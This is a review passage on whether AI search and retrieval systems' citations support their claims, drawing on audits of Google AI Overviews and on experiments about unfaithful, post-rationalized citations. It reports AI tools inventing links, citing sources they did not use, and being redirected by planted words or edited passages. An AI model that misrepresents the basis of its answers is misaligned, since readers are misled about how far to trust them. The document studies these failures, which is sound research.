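A score becomes less informative once designers use it to select answers. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On their ambiguous factual questions, this raised the automatic score from 75.3 to 83.9, but human raters' scores rose only from 74.7 to 79.3, about half as much.

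Even a perfect judge would establish only attributability, not that the model used the cited page to produce its answer or that the page is reliable. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that users need to be able to tell how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and that citations alone don't let them do this. If a system searches only council minutes, which are rarely wrong about when a bridge opened, a high grounding score is a good reason to believe the opening dates it gives. If it searches the open web, the same score gives a reader no reason to trust a date more than the page it came from.

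## How often cited sources support the claims of deployed systems

Google's AI Overviews are generated answers, with links, that appear above the ordinary results of many searches. Google reports that more than 2 billion people see them. Three audits in 2026 checked whether the linked pages support the claims in the overviews. Their estimates of the share supported range from about half to 89%.

### Washington University's audit

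For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, using an automated browser with no search history. Google showed an overview for 7,583 (13.7%) of the searches, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. They saved each overview and the text of the pages it cited, typically about eight.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split the overviews into single factual claims. It compared each claim with the full text of every page cited in the same overview and gave it one of five labels.

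| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict about it | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another named AXS as a seller of Coachella festival tickets, but none of its cited pages mentioned AXS.

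The researchers caution in a WashU summary (2026) that the unsupported share of 11% is an upper limit. They didn't collect text from social media sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which supplied about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also raised the figure, because forecasts often changed before the crawler saved the page.

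Other features of the audit could make the figure too low. Two people checked 100 overviews and found that the model had skipped about one in six factual claims, so those claims were never assessed. A claim also passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, so a reader might have to look through eight pages to find the support. The automated judge agreed with people on 98 of 100 verdicts and overstated the support in the other two.

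The audit also used searches on trending topics, which usually have plenty of fresh news coverage, and just over half of the searches were about sports. It therefore provides much less information about searches on obscure or older subjects, such as when a local bridge opened.

### Oumi's analysis

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Oumi searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. It did this in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. GPT-5 judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and HallOumi++, Oumi's unreleased checker,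 judged whether the cited text supported each claim.

Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Webb's breakdown shows that the links failed to fully support 37% of all answers in October and 56% in February, in a much smaller sample of the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews and citations from both versions. The Times article, which also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports these figures as shares of correct answers, and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* repeats them that way.

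| Result on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Among correct answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% (37/89) to about 60% (56/94). With 158 questions, each percentage in the table has a margin of error of up to eight points, so chance probably doesn't explain a rise of 19 points. But these questions make up less than 4% of the full set and may not be typical of it. The figure for Gemini 3 alone is more reliable. Of 1,609 overviews, 1,472 were correct, and 842 of those (57%) had at least one unsupported claim.

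An overview can answer the question correctly and still contain an unsupported claim, because GPT-5 judged only whether the overview answered the question, while HallOumi++ checked everything in it. If an overview correctly dates the Harwick Bridge to 1932, cites a history page for the date, and adds an unsourced remark about the architect, it counts as correct but not fully supported. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asked how anyone could know that such answers were true. In this example, a reader could check the date by opening the cited page.

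The Times gives an example in which the links wouldn't have helped much. An overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. One link led to a Facebook page with no date, another to a travel blog that was inexact about the opening date, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. Another overview denied that there was any record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to a list of members that included him.

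Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and "doesn’t reflect what people are actually searching on Google." Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on a corrected version that Google prefers. Errors in the answer key could change the accuracy figures, but they don't affect whether a cited passage supports a claim. Google's point about unrealistic searches applies to both accuracy and citation support, and Webb doesn't answer it.

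### Why the two audits differ

Much of the difference between 11% and 56% comes from counting different things. Xu and colleagues' 11% is the share of claims that were unsupported, while Oumi's 56% is the share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim. Xu and colleagues also found that only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, so about 58% had at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's result.

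Even if few claims are unsupported, most overviews can contain at least one, because each overview makes many claims. Xu and colleagues found about 13 per overview. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of being supported, only 0.89¹³, or 22%, of overviews would have every claim supported. The actual share is higher because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews.

Even when both audits count claims, Oumi found support for 67% of them and Xu and colleagues for 89%. This is likely in part because the judges compared the claims with different text. Many of Google's links open a page at a particular passage, and Oumi used those passages, whereas Xu and colleagues used the whole page. For example, an overview might mention the bridge's opening and its cost, but link to the sentence about the opening. If the page gives the cost two paragraphs later, the claim about cost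 could fail Oumi's test and pass Xu and colleagues' test. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may use text outside the linked passages.

The questions also differed. SimpleQA questions are about facts that few pages contain, while a trending search can draw on many recent articles. The judges had different rules for borderline cases too. Xu and colleagues accepted claims that the pages supported only in broader terms, but rejected claims on which the pages conflicted. Oumi hand-checked its support judge, HallOumi++, on only 25 accurate overviews, and other researchers can't easily test how strict it is because it isn't public.

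### Health questions

A third audit found a much lower rate of support. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, between 16 and 18 September 2026. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. Using the public version of Oumi's checker, HallOumi, they found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. One unsupported statement advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

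HallOumi turned out to be stricter than people. Human coders checked 100 statements and judged 67 of them supported. HallOumi had approved 51 of those 67 (76.1%) and 3 of the other 33 (9.1%). The correction for a judge's errors described earlier then gives

(0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091) ≈ 0.567

so the pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the cited statements. Because this depends on only 100 human judgments, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%.

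These percentages also leave out 4,996 factual statements with no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as ALCE's citation recall does, lowers the corrected share to about 40%. Overviews lacked sources most often for high-risk questions, where a mistake could do the most harm (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions).

In Xu and colleagues' audit, by contrast, health had the highest rate of support of any category, at 94.8% of claims, though the sample included only 74 health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their own questions were harder. This probably explains only part of the difference, because support in their data fell only from 52.2% on the least complex questions to 46.3% on the most complex. Their main conclusions also held when they repeated the analysis on shorter questions. Still, even the simplest HealthBench questions may be harder than a typical trending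 search.

The size of the unit may matter more, because HallOumi judged whole statements. If a statement makes three independent claims and each has an 89% chance of being supported, the chance that all three are supported is 70%, just above the top of the confidence interval. Google may also have changed the system between April and September. Running both judges on the same overviews would help separate these explanations.

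| Audit | Searches | What the judge checked | Text it used | Judge | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending topics, March–April 2026 | Single claims | Full text of all cited pages it could collect | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 89% |
| Webb | SimpleQA, February 2026 | Claims | Linked passages | HallOumi++ | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | HealthBench, September 2026 | Statements with citations | Cited pages it could read | HallOumi | 47% (57% corrected) |

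Oumi got its 67% with the newer, unreleased classifier, but Agnoli and colleagues compare it with their 47% as if both came from the same one. The last column therefore doesn't show that support fell between February and September, or that Google handles health questions worse than trivia.

### News and invented links

All three audits assume that a citation leads to a real page. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) reports a test of eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, in which some citations did not. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of twenty news publishers. They gave every tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

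The test used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results, so the articles weren't hard to find. Some publishers blocked the tools' web crawlers, and in those cases a tool could reasonably have declined to answer. Instead, the tools often gave wrong or speculative answers. The paid versions gave more answers that were confidently wrong than the free versions did, and a publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee that the company's tool would cite the publisher correctly.

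Some tools invented links to pages that don't exist, which a reader can discover with one click. A misgrounded citation, which leads to a real source that doesn't support the claim, is harder to detect because the reader has to read the page and perhaps know something about the subject. A low rate of invented links is therefore weak evidence that the remaining citations are good.

The tools also cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. Such a citation could pass all three audits of AI Overviews, because a copy can support a claim word for word. But it would credit the wrong publisher, and on the relay view the support is supposed to come from whoever did the reporting.

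The Tow Center's test isn't directly comparable to the other audits because it measured whether a tool could identify the source of a given text. The others started with a generated claim and checked its source. A tool that is poor at the first task could still be good at the second.

### Systems that have since changed

None of these results exactly describes the systems people use now. Oumi's October test measured a version that Google has since replaced. Google's *Just ask anything* announced that Gemini 3 had become the default model for AI Overviews. In July 2026, a Google executive confirmed that Search would send some questions to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Using Latest Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, 2026). Southern's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (2026) reports that by 12 November, Google was using Gemini 4 Hydrogen for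 the hardest AI Overview questions. All three audits of AI Overviews predate that change.

The Tow Center's results are even older. Its test included Grok-2 and a beta of Grok-3, and a year later Xu and colleagues used Grok 4.1 as their judge.

The replacements may not cite better, since accuracy rose with Gemini 3 in Oumi's comparison while full support fell. Because Search now sends different questions to different models, a single support rate may also average over systems that perform quite differently. To tell whether an upgrade helped, an auditor needs to ask the same questions before and after it and use the same judge, as Oumi did.

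### Support without a known origin

An audit of this kind can estimate how often cited pages support a system's claims if the sample is good. But like any grounding score, its result can't show whether the model used those pages.

Agnoli and colleagues found a reason to doubt that Gemini always relies on the pages it cites. They had GPT-4.1 score the overviews against criteria written by physicians. There was almost no correlation between an overview's accuracy and how well its cited pages supported it (0.01, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect). One might expect better-supported overviews to be more accurate if they took their medical content from those pages. Overviews without citations also scored about as well for accuracy and completeness (40.4% of the available points) as those with citations (39.2%).

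Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations, more than one of which could be true. The pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, so that following them doesn't improve an answer. Gemini may rely mostly on its weights. Or the system may write its answer first and look for matching citations afterwards. The researchers say they can't tell which are right without comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

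Two published error rates allow a rough comparison of answers to factual questions with and without retrieval. According to the Miami Herald, Google's analysis found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company said that AI Overviews were more accurate because they draw on search results. Oumi measured an error rate of 9% for the overviews, which is consistent with that claim. But the two figures come from different tests, and even a controlled comparison would show only that retrieval improves answers on average, not which page, if any, produced a particular claim.

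Outside auditors also can't see everything the model received. Webb notes that Gemini may have used sources that Google never showed to the user. Karnatak and colleagues argue that users also need to be able to inspect how a system retrieved its sources and to challenge the result. The audits of AI Overviews don't test whether users can do either.

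## Citations to sources the model did not use

A model that answers "1932 [2]" may have written the date from its weights and then cited document 2 because it contained the same year. The citation would then pass every check of support described so far, even though the model did not get the date from document 2.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate citation correctness, which is a matter of support alone, from citation faithfulness. On their definition, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

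1. The cited document is one that the system retrieved as context for the model.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One document contains "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and another contains "Berlin has the best night-life". If the model gets the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answers from memory and cites the first document because it supports the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it answers from memory and cites the second document because the word "Berlin" is in it, the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect. Wallat and colleagues call the last two cases post-rationalization. The first two cases produce the same output, so nobody can tell them apart by comparing the answer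 with the cited document.

### The planting experiment

If a citation reflects where a statement came from, adding irrelevant text to another document shouldn't change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained for RAG. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the model again.

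When the phrase was planted in a random document, the model cited that document for it in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents the model had predicted to be relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

The 57% figure comes from an experiment on one model, using inputs that the researchers had altered. They didn't check whether the model's answers came from memory. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) misreports the figure as the share of citations, in current RAG systems generally, for which the model answered from memory and found a source afterwards.

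### A version with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a more controlled version on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program takes a sentence from the answer, selects the four consecutive words with the most characters, and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
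3. The model answers the same question again, with the same instructions and the altered passage.
4. The program finds the new sentence that best matches the old one and checks whether it cites the altered passage.
5. The researchers subtract the rate at which the model cites that passage when it contains no planted words.

The result is the effect of planting:

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

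In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him that mentions the role. Another of the five passages summarized the plot of a Batman television episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to this summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

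Citations moved in this way for 14.0% of the cited sentences on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia and the last uses other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia rate as roughly one citation in seven, but their counts for the three datasets total 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight.

They also describe these citations as unfaithful, which the test does not establish. The original citation to the passage about Ledger may have been faithful, since the test shows only that four words were enough to move it. A citation that does not move may also be unfaithful, if the model answered from memory and the passage it first cited was still the closest match. The rates therefore measure how easily planted words redirect citations, and the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher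 or lower.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage might instead be following the instruction to use the passages, since that passage does contain the planted words. This explanation is plausible when the four words state a whole fact, such as "opened in July 1932", but less so for "Heath Ledger plays the", which doesn't name a role. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often each explanation applies.

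### Whether the control undercuts the 57%

Wallat and colleagues added phrases to documents that the model hadn't cited, but they had no control without the added phrases. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a control would have made no difference to the 57% result. Without the added phrase, the model would receive the original input and give its original answer, which doesn't cite the document. The control rate would therefore be zero by construction, as it was in Khan and Bhuyan's main test.

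The control matters more for documents that the model had already cited for something else. If a researcher counts any citation to such a document, the control rate is 100%, because the original answer cited it. Khan and Bhuyan's model cited these documents in 79% to 90% of cases after planting, which is a decrease, though without the control it would look like widespread post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues say they counted only citations for the planted phrase, so their 55% should not have this problem. When Khan and Bhuyan counted that way, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

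A different criticism does affect the 57%. Khan and Bhuyan object that the original experiment counted only the answers in which the old phrase reappeared. Wallat and colleagues report that the phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of cases. If none of the other answers cited the planted document for the phrase, the 57% would fall to about 36% to 40% of all answers.

That is still well above 14%, but the experiments differ in too many ways for the gap to show that larger models are worse. For instance, Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the planted document and keep the original citation, while Khan and Bhuyan's model had to choose one.

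### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The table shows the share of cited sentences whose citation moved to the planted words.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
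| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents clearly improved on the original model. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but only its 3-point increase on RAGTruth was statistically significant, and that increase was not significant under two alternative ways of running or scoring the test. Khan and Bhuyan attribute this to rewards that don't depend on the citations, so an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage is not penalized.

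The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, so it would probably have detected a fall from 14% to 7% on Natural Questions but could easily have missed a fall to 11%. Every model also received the same five passages, and the agents couldn't search, so they might behave differently in normal use. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

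Training a model directly on attribution seems more promising. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), an untrained model reported that a passage had influenced its answer in 98% of the cases where it had, but also in 65% of the cases where it hadn't. Training that compared the model's answers with and without possible influences lowered the 65% figure to between 21% and 38%, while the 98% figure fell only to between 86% and 92%. These results cover a model's reports about a passage, so they don't show that the same training would improve citations in ordinary answers.

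### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to study what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add a citation. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called activations at every token in every layer. Patching copies some of these activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

In one run, the model's input contained "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question asking for the capital of Uganda. In the other, an irrelevant document replaced the first sentence. The instructions told the model to cite the document only if it used it. After the model had named the capital, the researchers measured how strongly it preferred an opening bracket, which would begin a citation, to a period, which would end the sentence. They then scored each patch:

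score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the preference for a bracket is 4 with the relevant document and −6 with the irrelevant one. If copying one group of activations from the relevant-document run into the irrelevant-document run raises the preference from −6 to −1, the score is (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6), or 0.5, so those activations account for half of the difference in preference between the two runs.

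The patches showed that the model first matches names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result affects the activations at "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but swapping the activations at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. Many components in later layers then affect whether the model produces the citation. Disrupting just one could remove more than 60% of the citation behavior, but no single component could restore most of it.

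If the model cited a document because it took the answer from there, the activations at the answer should be among the most important. Van Dort and Heuss report that they weren't, and suggest that whether the model cites may depend on a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer. But they also found some effect at the answer's last tokens, and they think a correct answer there is necessary but not sufficient for a citation.

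Strengthening the components that promote citing restored more than 90% of missing citations on the simple questions with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct, which suggests that citing and answering are at least partly separate processes. But on harder questions with several documents, the same change raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so the two processes aren't fully independent. The study covers one fairly small model and didn't trace how the model produced its answers. Name matching could explain why "Heath Ledger plays the" attracted a citation, but that happened in a different model.

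### Finding out where an answer came from

Planting shows what makes a model cite a passage. The model that moved its citation to the Batman summary may have taken Ledger's name from the passage about him both times, because that passage stayed in its input. To find out whether an answer depends on a passage, researchers have to remove the passage or change its contents.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each sentence in the input contributes to a model's answer. The method deletes random sets of sentences and measures how probable the original answer is each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results, in which each sentence's weight is its estimated contribution. In one example, 32 such tests were enough for an input of 98 sentences. Because the method does not use the model's own citations, it can find a sentence that the model misread, even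 though that sentence does not support the mistaken answer.

Removing sentences in random groups also helps when two of them provide the same information. Suppose that a model answers "1932" with log-odds of 3 (a probability of about 95%) if its input contains either of two sentences giving that date, and −1 (about 27%) if it contains neither. Removing one of the two changes nothing, so a test that removes sentences one at a time gives neither any weight. But if each is absent half the time, the log-odds average 3 when the first is present and 1 when it is absent. Each sentence therefore gets a weight of about 2.

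ContextCite can't remove what the model learned in training, so like any removal test, it can miss pages that the model used but could have answered without. *Cited but Unused* tested ContextCite on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that it was no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages.

*Cited but Unused* used a different method to tell whether an answer came from the passages or from the model's memory. The researchers replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one everywhere it occurred in the passages and their titles, then asked the question again. An answer with the false value must have come from the passages, and they treated an answer with the original value as coming from memory. Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of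 the claims from memory still had citations.

The 7-billion-weight Qwen model repeated 8.2% of claims from memory in the test that replaced values, and 14.0% of its citations moved in the test that planted words on Natural Questions. These percentages are similar in size but measure different things, so a model could do badly on either kind of test and well on the other.

The largest model in the replacement tests had about 15 billion weights, and the largest in the planting tests was Command R+. None of these experiments included a current frontier model. Replacement rates rose with size among the Qwen models, but a Llama model with 8 billion weights had a higher rate than the largest Qwen, so size alone is a poor predictor of the rate. Researchers could run both tests on any commercial model that accepts documents as input, because the tests only require editing the documents and reading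 the answers.

### Is this a failure of basing?

A citation reports the basis of a claim, and either the basis or the report can be faulty without the other. If a historian learns the bridge's date from council minutes but mistakenly cites a newspaper, her belief is well based but her footnote is wrong. If she guesses the date and then cites the minutes, her footnote is fine but her belief isn't based on them. The model in the Ledger example may have made only the first mistake, but a model that answers from memory and then looks for a source is closer to the second.

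When a model answers from memory but cites a page it didn't use, the answer isn't based on that page under a causal theory of basing, because the page didn't cause it. The answer may still be based on the texts the model learned it from. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but some philosophers hold that the belief is still based on the forgotten reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A defender of models could say the same about an answer from memory, though the citation would still give the wrong basis.

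A reason can also sustain a belief that it didn't cause. Someone might guess that the bridge opened in 1932, read the minutes, and from then on believe it because of them. A model that writes an answer in a single pass can't do this, since "1932" is already in the text when it chooses the citation. But a system could draft an answer, look for supporting pages, and delete every claim for which it finds none. "1932" would then stay in the answer because a page supports it, even though the page had no effect on the draft. This system's answers are more plausibly based on its sources than those of a system that merely adds citations.

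On doxastic theories of basing, believing that a reason is a good one can be enough to base a belief on it, even if the reason didn't cause the belief. A model that answers from memory and then correctly judges that document 2 supports the answer might meet this condition, if it can have beliefs. A model that cites a page because "Uganda" occurs in it wouldn't, because matching a name doesn't involve judging that the page supports the answer.

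### What the reader needs

One reply is that this doesn't matter to the reader. If she opens the cited page and finds the date, she has her evidence, however the model arrived at its answer. Librarians sometimes remember a fact and then look for a book that confirms it, and nobody thinks this makes the book worthless.

This is a good reply when the source is reliable and the reader checks it. If document 2 is a copy of the council minutes, it supports 1932 whether or not the model used it. *Cited but Unused* therefore goes too far when it says that a passage can't confirm a claim it agrees with but didn't produce.

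But how a system chose a page can affect how strongly the page supports a claim. Suppose there are ten equally reliable-looking pages about the bridge, and nine give the correct year. One system picks a page at random and reports the year on it. It will cite a page that gives 1932 with probability 0.9 if that is the right year, and 0.1 if the right year is 1934, so the citation has a likelihood ratio of 9. Another system starts with the answer 1932 and searches for a page that gives that year. It will find one in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The reader can open that page and read the date herself, but unless she knows something more about the page, the citation gives her no more reason to believe the answer.

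Most readers don't open the cited page. They may assume from the citation that the model looked the answer up, and so trust it more. If the model actually answered from memory, the answer's reliability depends on how often the model's memory is correct. The difference also matters when facts change, because correcting the page will change an answer that depends on it but not one that comes from the model's weights.

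The reply fits the instrument view, according to which a citation only has to lead the reader to a useful page. It doesn't support the evidence view, because a page that only the reader uses gives the model no evidence.

### When memory and document would each be enough

The hardest case for the third condition of faithfulness is when the model already knows the date that the page gives. *The Deterministic Horizon* counts a citation as valid only if removing the cited paragraph would change the answer. By that rule, a citation to the history page fails whenever the model could have answered from its weights, even if it read the date on the page.

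That seems too strict. If someone has two good reasons for a belief and each is sufficient to cause it, the belief is normally based on both. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares such cases to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the one would hold it up. By analogy, a citation to the page would be incomplete because it leaves out the model's memory, but it wouldn't be false.

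The page might instead have been a backup that would have produced the answer if the model's memory had not. The philosopher Marshall Swain counts some reasons of this kind as bases for a belief, so on his theory an answer from memory could be based on a page that played no part in producing it. Wallat and colleagues' definition is stricter because it requires the page to have actually affected the answer.

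Replacing the date gives some evidence that the passages can usually determine what a model writes, even when it could answer without them. In *Cited but Unused*, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model could produce the original value without documents for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of these. However, the test makes the passages and the model's memory disagree, whereas in normal use they usually agree. The result doesn't show how much the passages contribute when both supply the same answer. Finding that out would require tracing how the model produced the date itself, a part of the process that van Dort and Heuss did not map.

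## When retrieved text and the model's prior knowledge disagree

Suppose a model answers from memory that the Harwick Bridge opened in 1932, and a search then returns a page that gives 1935. The model would repeat every misprint it retrieved if it always followed the page, and would gain nothing from searching if it always kept its own answer. Probability theory sets a standard for improving on both policies.

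### What a model should believe

Assume that the bridge opened in either 1932 or 1935, and that the model is 90% confident in 1932. How far the page should change this depends on how likely the page was to give 1935 in each case. If d stands for the fact that the page gives 1935, Bayes' rule is

P(1932 | d) = P(1932) · P(d | 1932) / [P(1932) · P(d | 1932) + P(1935) · P(d | 1935)]

A careful source might give 1935 with probability 0.95 if that is the right year, and with probability 0.02 if the right year is 1932. The model's confidence in 1932 should then be

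(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.018 / 0.113 ≈ 0.16

so it should answer "1935". For a careless source, the two probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.3. Confidence in 1932 then falls only to 0.27 / 0.33, or about 82%, and the model should keep its answer.

Comparing odds is quicker. At 90% confidence, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of 1932, so a page should change the answer only if its likelihood ratio in favor of 1935 is above 9. The careful source's ratio of 47.5 is high enough, but the careless source's ratio of 2 is not. A model that was 99% confident in 1932 would need a ratio above 99, so it should keep its answer even when the careful source gives 1935.

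To apply the rule, a model needs an estimate of how well calibrated it is. A calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. If a model is right only 60% of the time at that confidence, it should start from 60%, and even the careless page should reduce its confidence in 1932 to 43%. Real models can be off by a similar margin. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a test of how models handle conflicting documents, found that GPT-4o gave its closed-book answers about drug doses an average probability of 82%, but only 58% were right. On Olympic records it was underconfident, giving an average probability of 50% when 63% of its answers were right, so a single correction wouldn't work for every subject.

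Whether the model should switch also depends on how often the source is wrong, and in what way. Suppose two websites each get a fifth of their dates wrong. If the first site's errors are spread evenly over ten years, it will give 1935 in only 2% of cases where the right year is 1932. Its likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.02, or 40, and the model should switch to 1935. If the second site's errors all come from one misprint that gives 1935, its ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and the model should keep 1932.

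Finally, the fact may have changed since training. A bridge's toll can change, unlike its opening date. Suppose the model is 90% sure that the toll was £2 when its training ended, and there is a 30% chance that the toll has changed since. Its confidence that the toll is £2 today should be about 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. If the only alternative is £3, even the careless page could then make £3 more likely, lowering the model's confidence in £2 to 46%.

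### How often models give up correct answers

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested what models do when a document contradicts something they had got right. They first asked fifteen systems questions without documents and recorded which questions each system answered correctly. They then asked again with passages in the input, with one assertion edited to support a particular wrong answer of the same type. For one question, the right answer was *Tomb Raider* and the edited passage supported *Uncharted*.

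Zhou and colleagues tested each system under each of two instructions. The Strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth, "even if the documents appear mistaken". The Soft instruction allowed the model to use the documents but told it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". They also placed the edited assertion at the beginning, middle or end of the passage.

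Let K be the set of questions that a system answered correctly without documents. The misleading rate (MR) is

MR = (1 / |K|) · Σ m(q)

where the sum runs over the questions in K, and m(q) is 1 if the system gives the planted answer without also giving the correct one, and 0 otherwise. If a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then gives the planted answer to 20 of those 80, its misleading rate is 25%. The 20 questions it couldn't answer in the first place don't count.

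These are the average rates on TriviaQA-RC, a set of trivia questions:

| Systems | Strict | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Across this and two other question sets, the Strict instruction raised the average misleading rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. Some increase is unsurprising, because the instruction tells the model to follow documents even when they look wrong. But the instruction didn't clearly help when the documents were right. With unedited passages, each group's average accuracy on the trivia questions differed by at most half a percentage point between the two instructions.

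A separate experiment tested for a benefit more directly, using two models with 8 billion weights and 500 questions. The Strict instruction made the models abandon correct answers more often, by 14.0 and 9.7 points. The change in how often correct passages led them to fix wrong answers was too small to distinguish from chance (−2.1 and +0.1 points). Telling a small model to trust its documents may therefore cause more errors with little benefit, though larger models might benefit more.

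The search agents had the highest rates, even when they were allowed to use their own knowledge. Reinforcement learning may be part of the reason. If the documents an agent sees in training are usually right, rewarding correct answers also rewards following documents. Zhou and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, since the agents differ from the other systems in other ways and each system has its own set K. They also switched off live search, so an agent couldn't look for a second page to resolve the disagreement.

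A high misleading rate doesn't by itself show that a model is weighing evidence badly. A model that is 90% confident in 1932 should adopt a false date from the careful source described above, and the passages in these tests had no reliability ratings. The effect of position is harder to justify. Under the Strict instruction, systems adopted the planted answer to the trivia questions 37.0% of the time when it came at the end of the passage and 30.3% when it came in the middle. A sentence's position in a passage is normally no evidence of whether it is true, so Bayes' rule doesn't justify the difference. A smaller check on two models confirmed the gap between end and middle under the Strict instruction but not under the Soft one.

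### Following the right documents

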